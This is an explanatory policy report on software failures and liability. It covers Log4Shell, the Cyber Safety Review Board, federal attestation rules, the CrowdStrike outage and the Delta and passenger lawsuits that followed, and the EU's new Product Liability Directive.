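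In *CSRB's Opus One*, published in Communications of the ACM, the programmer Poul-Henning Kamp points out that the feature worked as its author had intended. As far as Kamp could tell, no accepted principle of software design ruled it out in 2013. Warnings came later, as when researchers at a 2016 security conference showed how attackers could run code through the same kind of lookup. Kamp could find no sign that Log4j's documentation, even after that research, warned about logging text from potentially hostile sources.

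On November 24, 2021, an engineer at the Chinese company Alibaba reported the flaw to the Apache Software Foundation, the nonprofit that supports Log4j. The developers worked in public, so anyone could watch them write the fix. On December 9, before they officially released it, a Chinese security company posted a partly obscured picture of a working attack. The Board suspected that the company had developed the attack from a test version of the fix, but could not confirm this.

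Apache released the update the next day. Within five days of the disclosure, the internet company Cloudflare was seeing 400 attempted attacks per second. Researchers found more flaws, and Apache issued three more updates before the end of the month, so engineers who had patched promptly had to patch again.

### Why companies could not find it

Log4j ranked only 252nd among software components by downloads, but almost 7,000 other open-source projects relied on it, and companies built those projects into products that they sold to other companies. A bank could therefore be running Log4j inside its billing system even though nobody at the bank had chosen it or knew it was there. Common scanning tools often missed these buried copies, and Apache had no list of customers to warn.

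A software bill of materials is a list of the components in a program, and it should make such a search quick. The Board spoke to representatives of organizations that already used these lists, and none reported using them to find vulnerable copies of Log4j. The lists described components inconsistently and often lacked version numbers, so computers could not process them reliably.

The search took a lot of work even at organizations that nobody attacked. One federal cabinet department spent 33,000 hours protecting its own networks, or about 16 years of full-time work for one person.

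Volunteers with other jobs maintained Log4j in their free time. The Cyber Safety Review Board concluded that a focused review by someone with the right security experience could have caught the flaw in 2013, but the volunteers did not have the resources for one. Apache's developers said that automated testing would not have found it.

### The emergency directive and the FTC's warning

On December 17, 2021, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued an emergency directive that gave federal civilian agencies two weeks to deal with the flaw. The order covered systems that accept data from the internet, as CISA's *Mitigating Log4Shell and Other Log4j-Related Vulnerabilities* explains. CISA already had the power to issue such orders to civilian agencies, but it could only advise private companies. Five weeks before Log4Shell, it had also created a catalog of vulnerabilities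 that attackers were known to be using. Agencies had to fix everything in the catalog, and CISA added the Log4j flaw on December 10.

At least one agency did not fix the flaw in time. In November 2022, CISA and the FBI disclosed that hackers sponsored by the Iranian government had entered a federal agency's network as early as February of that year, through a server still vulnerable to Log4Shell.

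The Federal Trade Commission had more power over private companies. On January 4, 2022, it warned that it would use "its full legal authority" against companies that failed to take reasonable steps to protect consumers' data from Log4Shell or similar flaws. It cited the credit bureau Equifax, which had agreed to pay up to $700 million after failing to patch a different free Apache program before a breach in 2017.

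The warning relied on the FTC's existing power over unfair and deceptive practices. Anecdotal reports to the Board suggested that it prompted many companies to act, which is plausible given the size of the Equifax settlement. But the FTC does not appear to have brought a case over Log4Shell. It threatened companies that used the software and held consumers' data, so the warning placed no responsibility on Log4j's developers.

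### The executive order of May 2021

In 2020, Russian intelligence hid malicious code in an update from the software company SolarWinds and used it to enter the networks of several federal agencies. President Biden responded in May 2021 with Executive Order 14028. It directed the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to describe secure software development practices, and the Office of Management and Budget, the White House's budget office, to require agencies to buy software from vendors that followed them. The order also covers attestation, a vendor's signed statement that it follows such practices, and lists of the components in a vendor's software.

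The order also directed the Department of Homeland Security to create a Cyber Safety Review Board, loosely modeled on the NTSB, and to have it review the SolarWinds attack first. The department did not set up the Board until February 2022, and then assigned it Log4Shell instead. Log4Shell may have hurried the Board's launch, but the government had decided to create the Board well before anyone reported the flaw.

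### What the Board found

The Board had 15 members, about half of them senior officials and the rest security experts from outside government, including executives from Google and Microsoft. It interviewed or requested information from nearly 80 organizations and individuals. The Board could not force anyone to answer and, unlike an air crash investigator, had no wreckage to examine. It published its report on July 11, 2022, after about 136 days, though the executive order allowed only 90.

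Most organizations cooperated with the Cyber Safety Review Board's review of Log4j, though some refused to provide all or part of what it asked for. In a review of its own work that October, the Board called Log4j an "easy" subject because few of the organizations involved were under investigation for their part in it (Cyber Safety Review Board, 2022). It expected less cooperation in reviews of a single company's mistakes.

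The Board found that attackers had exploited Log4Shell less than many experts predicted. It knew of no significant attack on critical infrastructure, such as power or water systems. But many organizations kept no record of attacks through Log4j, and victims mostly did not have to report them. Security researchers' scans for vulnerable servers were also hard to tell apart from attacks. The finding shows that no known catastrophe occurred in the first seven months, but it is much weaker evidence about the number of undetected or unreported intrusions. The Iranian break-in at a federal agency, for example, became public only after the Board's report.

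The Board predicted that vulnerable copies of Log4j would remain in use for "perhaps a decade or longer". Early evidence supports this. In late 2023, the security company Veracode scanned more than 38,000 applications and found that 2.8 percent still contained a version vulnerable to Log4Shell. That share is small, but attackers can automatically search the whole internet for vulnerable systems.

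The Cyber Safety Review Board's *CSRB Review* summarizes the Board's 19 recommendations, none of which was binding. Many restated ordinary good practice, such as keeping an inventory of software and planning how to handle vulnerabilities. Others called for better training and more money for open-source projects. The last five (15 to 19) were the most ambitious, but most were proposals to study an idea rather than carry it out.

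| Recommendation | Outcome |
|---|---|
| 15. Explore a basic transparency requirement for federal software vendors | The budget office required attestation and let agencies ask for ingredient lists, but made both optional in 2026 |
| 16. Examine a voluntary system for reporting software safety problems anonymously, like NASA's for aviation | No such system exists |
| 17. Explore a center that would keep an inventory of all software in federal agencies | CISA apparently never opened one; agencies keep their own inventories |
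| 18. Have a National Academy of Sciences forum study incentives for secure software, including liability reform | The forum apparently published no such study |
| 19. Convene a working group on better ways to identify vulnerable software, to finish within three years | No new standard followed |

The White House separately addressed the subject of recommendation 18 in its 2023 cybersecurity strategy, which called for software liability. The work behind recommendation 19 arguably went backward. Starting in February 2024, NIST fell far behind in analyzing new entries for its National Vulnerability Database, which many organizations use to identify flawed software.

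The Board also wanted faster progress on a law Congress had passed in March 2022, which requires operators of critical infrastructure to report serious cyber incidents within 72 hours. These reports could eventually supply the data the Board lacked. Congress had been considering such bills since the summer of 2021, so Log4Shell at most helped the law pass. CISA had to write detailed rules before the requirement could take effect, and it missed its October 2025 deadline.

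Hidden copies of software have remained hard to find since the report. In November 2026, CISA warned of a serious flaw in Java itself that researchers call Java4Shell. *CISA warns of ‘Java4Shell,’ an AI-found Java bug* (Greig, 2026) reports that the agency told organizations to search their inventories for affected copies, including those inside other companies' products. Engineers had faced much the same task in December 2021.

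### Money and a bill for open-source security

Companies promised money quickly. The White House met technology firms and open-source groups about software security in January 2022. In February, the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, announced Alpha-Omega, a project to help the maintainers of 10,000 widely used programs find and fix flaws. Google and Microsoft gave it an initial $5 million. In May, the foundation and its parent, the Linux Foundation, published a two-year plan that would cost about $150 million, and companies pledged $30 million toward it.

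Federal spending was smaller. In 2024 the government announced an $11 million project to measure how much open-source software critical infrastructure relies on. The measurements could help officials decide which software to support, but the money did not pay anyone to maintain it. In Communications of the ACM, Kamp proposed funding developers directly by choosing one promising open-source developer each month and paying that person $10,000 a month for five years, with no conditions. The plan would eventually cost $7.2 million a year. Kamp admitted that some recipients would waste the money but expected most to do something useful that the market would not pay for.

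Log4Shell inspired the Securing Open Source Software Act, which Senators Gary Peters and Rob Portman introduced in September 2022 after their committee held a hearing on the flaw that February. The bill would have required CISA to develop a method for assessing the risk of open-source components and to apply it to those that federal agencies use. It would have placed no duties on the developers. The committee approved the bill, but neither the original nor a 2023 version became law.

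CISA did some of the same work without the statute. It hired open-source specialists and published a plan for open-source security in September 2023. Because no law requires this work, a later administration can drop it.

### The attestation requirement, 2022 to 2026

The budget office introduced the attestation requirement in September 2022, two months after the Board's report. A vendor's chief executive or a delegate had to sign a form stating that the company followed certain practices, such as protecting the systems it used to build its software and making a good-faith effort to check third-party components. A deliberately false statement could be a crime.

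The budget office exempted free software that agencies downloaded directly, so Log4j's volunteers did not have to sign an attestation. But a company that sold the government a product containing Log4j had to sign one for that product. This placed the duty on a business that the government was paying and that could afford to check what it had included.

CISA did not publish the final form until March 2024. Vendors of critical software had until June of that year to sign it, and other vendors until September. Since vendors generally assessed themselves, the signatures were weak evidence of how they developed software. In January 2025, four days before leaving office, President Biden ordered a stricter system in which vendors would have to submit supporting evidence for CISA to check.

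President Trump removed those additions in June 2025 but left the basic requirement alone. In January 2026 the budget office withdrew its 2022 policy, criticizing it as unproven and burdensome. Agencies may still ask vendors for the form or an ingredient list, but they no longer have to. They must decide how to judge the security of what they buy.

Vendors of critical software had therefore faced a binding deadline for only about 19 months. The requirement does not meet the five-year test, and Log4Shell probably did not cause it, because the 2021 order had already called for it. The flaw probably made the case for ingredient lists easier to explain. A procurement rule that would have added these demands to federal contracts in general had still not taken effect when the budget office changed its policy.

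### The end of the Board's work

After Log4Shell, the Board reviewed the hacking group Lapsus$ and then a Chinese intrusion into Microsoft's email service. It called Microsoft's security culture inadequate, and the company's chief executive, Satya Nadella, told employees to put security ahead of other priorities. This third report seems to have had more direct influence than the Log4j report, perhaps because it concerned a single company that could act on the criticism.

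In January 2025, just after President Trump took office, the Department of Homeland Security dismissed the members of all its advisory boards, including the Cyber Safety Review Board, according to Axios' *Board firings, loyalty tests thin out U.S. government's cyber bench* (2025). The department's memo referred to "eliminating the misuse of resources", according to SecurityWeek's *DHS Disbands Cyber Safety Review Board*. The Board was then examining Salt Typhoon, a Chinese intrusion into American telephone networks, and never finished its review.

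The Board was easy to shut down because no statute established it. In its October 2022 review, it had asked Congress for one, along with a limited power to demand information, a permanent staff and a regular budget. Congress provided none of these, and the Board continued to depend on CISA for money and staff. CERT, the response team founded after the Morris worm, also lacked legal authority, but it belonged to a university-run center and did daily work that others relied on. The Board met only after major incidents, so fewer people would notice its absence.

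Greene (2025), in *What's Next for the Cyber Safety Review Board?*, identifies another weakness, the Board's closeness to CISA, and considers it perhaps the biggest mistake in the Board's design. Greene led the team that drafted the 2021 order and later served on the Board. During the Salt Typhoon attack, companies worried that anything they told CISA's emergency responders would reach the Board's investigators, and Greene spent months assuring them that it would not. Having helped create the Board, Greene has reason to want it back, but this criticism is more credible because it is of Greene's own work.

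The administration repealed other orders on cybersecurity but kept the one that established the Board, which Greene took as a sign that it might return. MeriTalk reported that four Democratic senators had asked the department to revive it. In November 2026, outages hit Microsoft, the FAA, the bank JPMorgan Chase and the National Security Agency within days of each other. Rosenzweig (2026) complained in *Quo iisti CSRB?* that there was still no Board to investigate them. That same week, DiMolfetta (2026) reported on a proposal for a new body in *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board*. The Board worked for about three years and for now exists only on paper, so it does not count as a lasting change unless someone revives it.

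### Why nobody sued Log4j's makers

Log4j's license provides the software "as is", without any warranty. It also excludes liability for damages, including those caused by negligence, except where the law forbids this, as with some grossly negligent acts. The Washington Supreme Court had enforced a license term against Mortenson, which had paid for its faulty bidding program. A company that had paid nothing for Log4j would have had an even weaker argument for better terms.

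Other legal claims looked no stronger. Product liability generally applies to businesses that sell products, and Log4j was written by volunteers who gave it away. Most of the known costs were staff hours, which the economic loss rule usually prevents claimants from recovering in a negligence suit. Where attackers did break in, a claimant would also have had to explain why the programmers should be liable for someone else's crime.

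Suing the volunteers would also have recovered little money. The losses were spread over a huge number of organizations, few of which had suffered a known disaster, and the volunteers could not have paid for even a small part of the total. A company with a serious loss would have done better to sue the vendor whose product contained Log4j, but the contract would have capped the vendor's liability.

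Kamp argues that it is unreasonable to expect people who write free software to foresee how others will use it. In 1994 Kamp wrote a temporary tool for scrambling passwords, and two years later it was protecting about half the passwords on a much larger internet. This is a good reason not to hold volunteers liable, but it does not excuse companies that built Log4j into products and charged for them. Those companies knew what the products were for and could have paid for a review that might have found the flaw. The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act draws roughly this distinction, but the United States has no general law like it.

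Alibaba, whose engineer discovered the flaw, received one of the few reported penalties over Log4Shell. Chinese rules require companies to report vulnerabilities in their own products to the government within two days. Alibaba told the authorities 19 days after it told Apache, and media reports said the Chinese industry ministry then suspended it from an information-sharing partnership. The Cyber Safety Review Board could not confirm the reason for the suspension. It thought the engineer had acted responsibly, and worried that such a punishment would discourage others from warning developers about flaws in their software.

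## The CrowdStrike outage: large losses and contract limits

Unlike the volunteers who maintain Log4j, CrowdStrike is a large public company that sells security software under contract. On July 19, 2024, it crashed millions of its customers' computers with a faulty update, without any attacker's involvement. If financial loss alone could make a US software maker pay far more than its contract allows, this outage should have done so.

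### How one extra field crashed Windows

CrowdStrike's main product, Falcon, monitors computers for signs of an attack. Its sensor, the software installed on each machine, runs partly in the Windows kernel, the core of the operating system. This lets the sensor start early and block malicious programs, but an error in the kernel can crash the whole computer instead of a single program.

CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) describes two kinds of update. New versions of the sensor go through long testing, including a Microsoft certification program. Between versions, CrowdStrike sends small files that specify new kinds of behavior for the sensor to look for. The company treats these files as configuration data, not code, so new ones do not need their own certification. Microsoft's program had tested the sensor only with the files that were current at the time of testing.

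In February 2024, CrowdStrike gave the sensor a new template for detecting attacks that misuse named pipes, a channel through which Windows programs exchange data. The template's definition listed 21 fields, but the sensor's code supplied values for only 20. The mismatch did no harm for five months because every file sent to customers had a wildcard in the last field. A wildcard accepts any value, so the sensor never tried to read the missing one. CrowdStrike's 12 automated test cases used the same wildcard, so they did not reveal the mismatch.

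The July 19 file contained a specific condition for the 21st field. CrowdStrike's checking program approved the file because it, too, was designed for a sensor that supplied 21 values. The sensor had no 21st value, so it read past the end of its list into other memory and crashed Windows. According to CrowdStrike's *Executive Summary Root Cause Analysis Channel File 291* (2024), an attacker could not have exploited the error, so it was a bug but not a vulnerability.

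CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. Many of the crashed machines kept restarting before they could download a correction, so technicians had to delete the file by hand. About 99 percent of the sensors were back online by July 29.

The outage was so large because CrowdStrike did not release the file in stages. Customers could choose to run an older, better-tested version of the sensor, but that choice did not apply to content files, which went to everyone at once. If the company had started with a small group of machines, it would probably have seen them crash and stopped the release.

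### Who counted the losses

Microsoft estimated that the update crashed 8.5 million computers, less than 1 percent of all Windows machines. Many of the crashed computers belonged to airlines, banks and hospitals. Passengers who later sued CrowdStrike alleged that airlines canceled over 5,100 flights on the first day and delayed up to 46,000, according to Bloomberg Tax's *CrowdStrike Defeats Air Traveler Class Action Over Mass Outage*.

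The most quoted estimate of the cost is $5.4 billion for the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue. Parametrix, which insures businesses against cloud outages, published the figure within a week of the outage, when some victims were still repairing their systems, so it is a model's output rather than a count. It excludes Microsoft's own losses, smaller companies and everyone outside the United States.

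Delta Air Lines says the outage cost it $550 million in lost revenue and extra expenses, less $50 million it saved on fuel. It canceled about 7,000 flights in five days. The same update hit United Airlines, which canceled about 1,500, according to the Atlanta newspaper AJC (2026). American Airlines had largely recovered by the first evening.

Delta said that 60 percent of its most important applications ran on Windows and that it had to physically reset 40,000 servers, according to Travel Weekly's *DOT ends inquiry of CrowdStrike crash that plagued Delta*. CrowdStrike and Microsoft blamed the airline for handling the recovery badly and refusing their help, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals. Even if CrowdStrike is liable for the crash, a court may have to decide how much of the $500 million resulted from the update and how much from the way Delta had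 built its systems.

### Delta's lawsuit

Delta Air Lines sued CrowdStrike in a Georgia state court in October 2024, and CrowdStrike sued Delta. Delta's *Complaint* (2024) includes claims for breach of contract, fraud, product defect, gross negligence and computer trespass. Delta accused CrowdStrike of having "cut corners" and avoided the testing it advertised, as quoted in ABC News' *Delta sues cybersecurity firm CrowdStrike over tech outage that canceled flights*.

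Breach of contract may be the easiest of these claims to prove, but the liability cap makes it worth little. CrowdStrike's lawyer, Michael Carlinsky, said the contract limits damages to "single-digit-millions of dollars", according to Transportation Today's *Georgia judge dismantles most of Delta’s $500M lawsuit against CrowdStrike*. Even a cap just under $10 million would cover less than 2 percent of Delta's claimed loss, so Delta needs a claim that the cap does not cover to recover the rest.

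Delta's most promising claim is gross negligence. On May 16, 2025, Judge Kelly Lee Ellerbe allowed it to proceed despite the economic loss rule. The judge cited Delta's allegation that CrowdStrike would have found the error by testing the update on a single computer, as Stempel reported for Reuters. At that stage, a judge assumes that the facts in the complaint are true and decides only whether they would support a claim, so Delta still has to prove them.

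CrowdStrike's own account of the cause makes the allegation believable, because the sensor crashed the next time Windows sent it the relevant kind of notification. But Georgia law defines gross negligence as the absence of even slight care. CrowdStrike can answer that it ran the file through a checking program, had stress-tested the template, and had already released several similar files without trouble. Delta can reply that these checks all shared one false assumption and that nobody tested the file itself on a real machine. A jury could reasonably find that this was only ordinary negligence, and the cap would then probably hold.

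Ellerbe also let the computer trespass claim proceed. Delta says it had turned off automatic updates and never authorized this one. Toshiba's customers made a similar claim under the federal computer-crime statute before Congress blocked such suits in 2001, but Delta is relying on a Georgia statute, which requires proof that the defendant knew it had no authority to use the computer. That will be difficult to prove because Delta had hired CrowdStrike to keep its security software up to date.

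Press accounts of the ruling differ, mainly over fraud. Reuters reported in *Delta can sue CrowdStrike over computer outage that caused 7,000 canceled flights* (2025) that Delta could pursue much of its case, while Transportation Today reported that the judge had dismissed most of it, including the fraud claims. A narrower fraud claim, about an alleged promise not to open an unauthorized "back door" into Delta's computers, appears to have survived. Delta could get past the cap by proving gross negligence alone, which makes the disagreement over fraud less important.

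The two companies were still exchanging evidence in March 2026, and the case remained open that June. Of the main lawsuits, only this one could produce an important ruling on what a software vendor owes a business customer for a bad update. If the companies settle, as AECL did with the Therac-25's victims, later courts will have only a trial judge's early ruling to follow.

### Passengers and the airline law

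Stranded travelers had no contract with CrowdStrike, so no cap limited their claims. They sued for negligence and public nuisance, a claim for harm to the public at large. The U.S. District Court for the Western District of Texas' *Order* (2025) lists their losses, including hotel bills, new tickets, Uber rides, vacation days and the cost of a house-sitter. One passenger reported anxiety, chest pains and headaches.

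The court dismissed the suit on June 18, 2025, without deciding whether CrowdStrike had been careless. It relied on the federal Airline Deregulation Act, which stops states from enforcing any law "related to a price, route, or service of an air carrier". Congress wanted to prevent states from reregulating airlines after it had deregulated them. Courts read "related to" broadly and apply it to negligence claims as well as statutes.

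The judge first found that the Act would have barred the same claims against the airlines, because those claims concerned delays, rebooking, meals and baggage. The passengers replied that CrowdStrike was not an airline and sold the same software to other industries. But courts had already used the Act to protect an airline's website vendor and a company that ran its customer chat. The passengers had also argued that airlines depended heavily on CrowdStrike, which made it hard to claim that its work was only remotely connected to air travel.

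The judge added that liability would lead security vendors to change their services for airlines and charge airlines more. This reasoning is weaker, because liability for almost any supplier, from caterers to fuel companies, could raise an airline's costs. The ruling keeps an exception for physical injuries caused by operating or maintaining an aircraft, such as those in a crash, but not for being stranded in an airport.

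In May 2026, the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit (2026) upheld the dismissal with a single word, "AFFIRMED", and did not publish the decision as precedent. In June, the passengers asked the full court to reconsider, emphasizing the stress and physical injuries they had suffered while stranded (Chiem, 2026, *Flyers Ask Full 5th Circ. To Rehear CrowdStrike IT Outage Suit*).

The ruling does not generally protect CrowdStrike from lawsuits by people who have no contract with it. A hospital patient harmed by the outage would not face this obstacle, and one with a physical injury would also largely avoid the economic loss rule. None of the main lawsuits comes from such a patient.

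Passengers have done somewhat better against Delta. In May 2025, a federal judge in Georgia used the same airline law to dismiss many of their claims, but let them sue over Delta's alleged refusal to give full refunds, as 2LT reports. The Act does not stop passengers from enforcing an airline's own contract. In January 2026, the judge let them pursue some of the dismissed claims in revised form (Caulder 2026, *Delta Customers Get Green Light For Tweaked IT Outage Suit*). That case was also still open in June.

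### Shareholders and insurers

Shareholders sued CrowdStrike within two weeks of the outage, alleging that it had misled them about how well it tested its software, among other things. A federal judge in Texas dismissed the case on January 12, 2026. The shareholders did not revise their complaint or appeal, so the judgment is final, according to CrowdStrike's *Commitments and Contingencies*, a note to the accounts in its March 2026 annual report. Other shareholders had sued CrowdStrike's directors and officers on the company's behalf, as Boeing's shareholders did after the 737 MAX crashes. Judges had paused most of those suits until the first case ended.

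United Airlines claimed on its cyber insurance, which covered up to $200 million of losses beyond the first $50 million. It calculated its covered loss from the outage at $113.7 million. Seven insurers paid in full, but an eighth, Homesite, refused to pay a $5 million share. United sued Homesite in July 2026, according to Insurance Business' *United Airlines says Homesite alone refused to pay its CrowdStrike claim* (2026). CrowdStrike is not a defendant in that suit.

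The dispute is mainly about $20.4 million that United spent on passengers' meals, hotels, travel credits and other costs. United says federal rules required these payments and that its policy covers compensation an airline must legally pay. Homesite answers that third parties have already compensated United in full, according to Law360's *United's CrowdStrike Losses Not Covered, Cyber Insurer Says*. The court has to interpret an insurance policy, so its decision is unlikely to affect what software makers owe.

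Insurers, rather than CrowdStrike, covered much of United's loss. An insurer that pays a claim can often sue whoever caused the loss, but it takes over the customer's rights, so the same liability cap would apply. Insurers may find it easier to raise prices or exclude such outages from future policies.

CrowdStrike recorded about $178 million in expenses related to the outage over its two financial years to January 2026, net of expected insurance payments. This figure includes legal and other professional services, so it does not measure compensation. The company also offered settlements to some customers, but described the total as "immaterial" and said its insurance would cover all of it.

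### Congress and the transport department

The House Homeland Security Committee asked CrowdStrike's chief executive, George Kurtz, to testify. The company instead sent Adam Meyers, a senior vice president, who apologized at a subcommittee hearing on September 24, 2024. Meyers explained the mismatch in the fields and said that CrowdStrike released 10 to 12 content updates a day. Congress passed no law in response. Most US proposals on software liability concern security flaws that attackers exploit, so they would not have covered this outage.

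The Cyber Safety Review Board, which had investigated Log4Shell, was still operating at the time but never reviewed the outage. CrowdStrike therefore supplied most of the public evidence about its own failure, although it hired two outside companies to review its code. In its detailed report, CrowdStrike admits several mistakes, but it explains the software's behavior much better than it explains why nobody had insisted on a staged release.

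The Department of Transportation opened an investigation into Delta within days of the outage. Pete Buttigieg, then the transportation secretary, wanted to know whether the airline was following the law and taking care of its passengers. The department could require airlines to pay refunds and keep their promises to customers, but it had no comparable power over CrowdStrike.

The department closed the inquiry in November 2025 without seeking a penalty, but the decision did not become public until June 2026. It found that Delta had provided prompt refunds and adequate help with baggage, and told the airline to notify passengers of their right to a refund. In 2024 it had reported a "high volume of consumer complaints" against Delta. The change of administration may explain part of the difference. The department was also reversing penalties against other airlines, including an $11 million fine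 on Southwest for its 2022 breakdown (Shepardson, 2026, *US closes probe into 2024 Delta Air Lines meltdown*).

This left passengers with few options. The Airline Deregulation Act blocks most state-law claims because airline service is a federal matter. The federal regulator took no action against the airline and had no authority over the vendor.

The Justice Department and the SEC have asked CrowdStrike about the outage and about how it recorded revenue from certain customers. The revenue questions fall under ordinary securities law. Neither agency had announced a case when the company described the requests in March 2026.

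No government appears to have adopted a binding rule because of the outage. Several related rules came into force or moved forward soon afterwards, but work on them had begun before the outage. The British government announced a Cyber Security and Resilience Bill on July 17, 2024, two days before the outage. The European Parliament had approved the Cyber Resilience Act that March, and the EU's rules on technology failures at financial firms date from 2022. The outage gave supporters of these measures a good example and may have influenced how regulators apply them.

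### What CrowdStrike and Microsoft changed

CrowdStrike had fixed the main weaknesses or scheduled fixes for them within a month. AECL needed more than a year to settle on a full set of repairs for the Therac-25, even with two regulators pressing it, but the computers running CrowdStrike's software were much easier to update.

| Weakness | CrowdStrike's change | Date |
|---|---|---|
| The template defined 21 fields and the code supplied 20 | An automatic check compares the two numbers when CrowdStrike builds the sensor | July 27, 2024 |
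| The sensor could read past the end of its list | The sensor checks the length of the list first | July 25, 2024; release to all affected versions planned by August 9 |
| Tests used only a wildcard in the last field | Tests try a specific condition in every field | Reported August 6, 2024 |
| The checking program assumed 21 values | The program rejects files that refer to more fields than the sensor supplies | Planned for August 19, 2024 |
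| Every machine received a new file at once | Files go to successively larger groups, and customers can choose when and where to install them | Reported August 6, 2024 |

The last change is the most important because it works even if nobody can predict the next bug. However, a file that describes a new kind of attack now takes longer to reach some machines, which lack protection against that attack until it arrives. CrowdStrike had good reason to send out its files quickly, but it did not need to send each one to everyone in the same hour.

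Most customers stayed with CrowdStrike, which kept about 97 percent of its existing subscription revenue in the quarter after the outage. The company offered them "customer commitment packages" with extra products and more flexible terms. Customers may have stayed even if they were dissatisfied, because replacing security software on thousands of computers is expensive and risky.

Little evidence suggests that the outage changed the industry's contracts. Large customers may have negotiated better terms in private, but CrowdStrike's 2026 annual report still describes a general warranty that its services will meet industry standards and largely match its documentation. The company also covers certain costs for one group of customers if an attacker breaches their systems, but this does not include outages that CrowdStrike causes. It reports that its warranties and related promises to customers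 have never cost it a material amount.

Microsoft faced a larger design problem, because other security companies also run software in the Windows kernel. It met with several of them in September 2024, and that November it announced the Windows Resiliency Initiative, a set of changes meant to make such failures rarer and easier to repair. One feature lets Microsoft send a fix to computers that cannot start normally, so technicians do not have to visit each one. In June 2025, Microsoft said it would soon give security companies an early version of a system for running their products outside the kernel, where a crash should not bring down the whole computer.

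Moving security software out of the Windows kernel will take time. CrowdStrike wrote in August 2024 that "significant work remains" before a strong security product could do without the kernel for even some of its functions. Microsoft also sells security software that competes with CrowdStrike's, and in 2009 it promised the European Commission that it would give rivals the same access to Windows as its own products. If Microsoft pushed competitors out of the kernel but kept its own software there, it would probably face a complaint from them.

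No statute or regulation in the United States specifically requires CrowdStrike to keep releasing its files in stages. If it stopped but continued to advertise the practice, the FTC could accuse it of deceiving customers, and Delta's lawyers could use the change against it. CrowdStrike could avoid the FTC accusation by changing its advertising.

Microsoft's program for security companies is the closest thing to a binding rule. Since 2025, it has required members to release updates gradually, in groups, and to watch for problems during the release. A company that refuses could lose its membership and some of the access to Windows that security products need. This gives Microsoft some of the power of a licensing regulator over its competitors, but Microsoft can relax the requirement at any time.

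## Making software makers liable: Europe's new laws and the stalled US proposals

The European Union was already completing two laws that cover most kinds of software when the CrowdStrike outage happened. The Product Liability Directive makes companies pay for certain harms from defective software even if they were careful. The Cyber Resilience Act requires companies to secure their products and report attacks. In the United States, official bodies called for software liability in 2020 and 2023, but Congress has not acted. None of these efforts began with one famous failure, so they are a useful comparison with the laws that did.

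### What the European directive covers

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853*, the Product Liability Directive, replaces a 1985 law. Under both, a manufacturer must compensate people for harm caused by a defective product, even if it took every reasonable precaution. Lawyers used to disagree about whether software was a product. The new directive defines software, including AI systems, as a product, whether it runs on the customer's device or the supplier's servers.

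European laws open with recitals, which give the reasons for the law. The recitals on why the 1985 law needed revision cite new technologies, global supply chains and the difficulty of proving claims about complex products, but no accident. The European Commission proposed the revision in September 2022, almost two years before the CrowdStrike outage.

The directive protects people, not companies, and only against some kinds of harm.

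| Harm | Does it give a right to compensation? |
|---|---|
| Death, physical injury or medically recognized psychological injury | Yes |
| Damage to a person's other property | Yes, unless the owner uses it only for work |
| Destruction or corruption of a person's data | Yes, unless the person uses the data for work, even partly |
| Damage to the defective product itself | No |
| A leak of private information | Not by itself |
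| Purely financial loss | Not by itself |
| A company's own losses | No |

A victim with a qualifying harm can also recover the resulting financial losses, such as lost wages. The directive does not cover purely financial losses, which makes it similar to the American economic loss rule. Paramjit Singh would have a claim because a faulty monitor destroyed his heart, but the construction firm Mortenson would not, because it lost only money on a bid.

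The directive's main addition is compensation for lost personal data. If a faulty program erases someone's family photographs, the maker must pay to recover them, though it owes nothing if the owner has a free backup. The Austrian blogger Januschewsky (2026) points out in *Neue Produkthaftung* that the directive also abolishes a €500 deductible on property damage. This makes small claims against software makers possible, but few people will probably go to court over them.

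### Evidence, updates and contract terms

A claimant must still prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but the directive makes this easier. Once the claimant has shown a plausible case, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence. The court presumes that the product was defective if the company refuses to disclose it, if the product obviously malfunctioned in normal use, or if it broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant needs to show only that a defect, or its link to the harm, is likely. The company can rebut any of these presumptions.

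Europe's new rules might have helped the parents of India Graves, whose case over their daughter's monitor failed when the judges excluded their software experts. A European court could ask whether a defect was likely, instead of requiring full proof of one. But the monitor's log of the alarm sounding would still have been strong evidence against the parents.

Businesses are nervous about the presumptions. The European Justice Forum, which represents business interests in Brussels, has asked the Commission for guidance on them, according to Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU’s New Product Liability Directive*. Court-ordered disclosure will also be a big change in countries where litigants have traditionally had little access to each other's documents.

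The directive also accounts for software changing after its sale. A manufacturer can normally escape liability by proving that a defect probably arose after the product went on the market. It cannot use this defense for software it still controls, which includes any software it can update. It is therefore responsible for a faulty update and for failing to supply one that the product needs to stay safe. If a hacker exploits a defect, that does not reduce what the manufacturer owes the victim.

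The directive also forbids contracts from limiting these claims, so liability caps do not work against an injured person. Manufacturers have one broad defense, which applies if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. This will rarely help with an ordinary bug, because a bug that a company failed to look for was still discoverable.

Volunteers who write free software outside any commercial activity are exempt from liability, but a company that builds their code into a commercial product is liable for defects in it. The company may agree in advance not to pass the cost back to a small firm that supplied a software component, without reducing the victim's compensation.

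### The five failures under European law

All five failures happened too early for the directive to apply. But suppose each product had gone on sale in Europe under the new rules and caused the same harm there.

| Failure | Who could claim | Who could not |
|---|---|---|
| Therac-25 | The patients, or their heirs | Clinics that lost the use of a machine |
| Morris worm | Practically nobody | Universities and laboratories that lost staff time and computer time |
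| 737 MAX | The families of the dead | Airlines that lost revenue |
| Log4Shell | Anyone whose private files an attacker destroyed, against the company that sold the affected product | Organizations that paid for the cleanup, and anyone who sued Log4j's volunteers |
| CrowdStrike | Anyone the outage physically injured | Delta, other businesses and nearly all stranded passengers |

The Therac-25's victims would have benefited most from the directive's rules on proof. Nobody established what caused the first three overdoses, but a court may treat a product as defective if another from the same series has already been proven defective. Proof of a defect in the Tyler machine could therefore have helped the patients in Marietta and Hamilton. If AECL had relied on its claim that an overdose was impossible, it would have risked an order to disclose its test records.

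Under the directive, the FAA's approval of the 737 MAX would give Boeing little protection. A maker is not liable for a defect that results from obeying a legal requirement, but no law required Boeing to connect MCAS to a single sensor. The directive leaves compensation for grief to national law, so the families' rights to it would vary by country.

If attackers used Log4Shell to delete a customer's personal files through a commercial product, the customer could claim compensation from the company that sold it. If they only copied the files, the customer would need to use data protection law instead.

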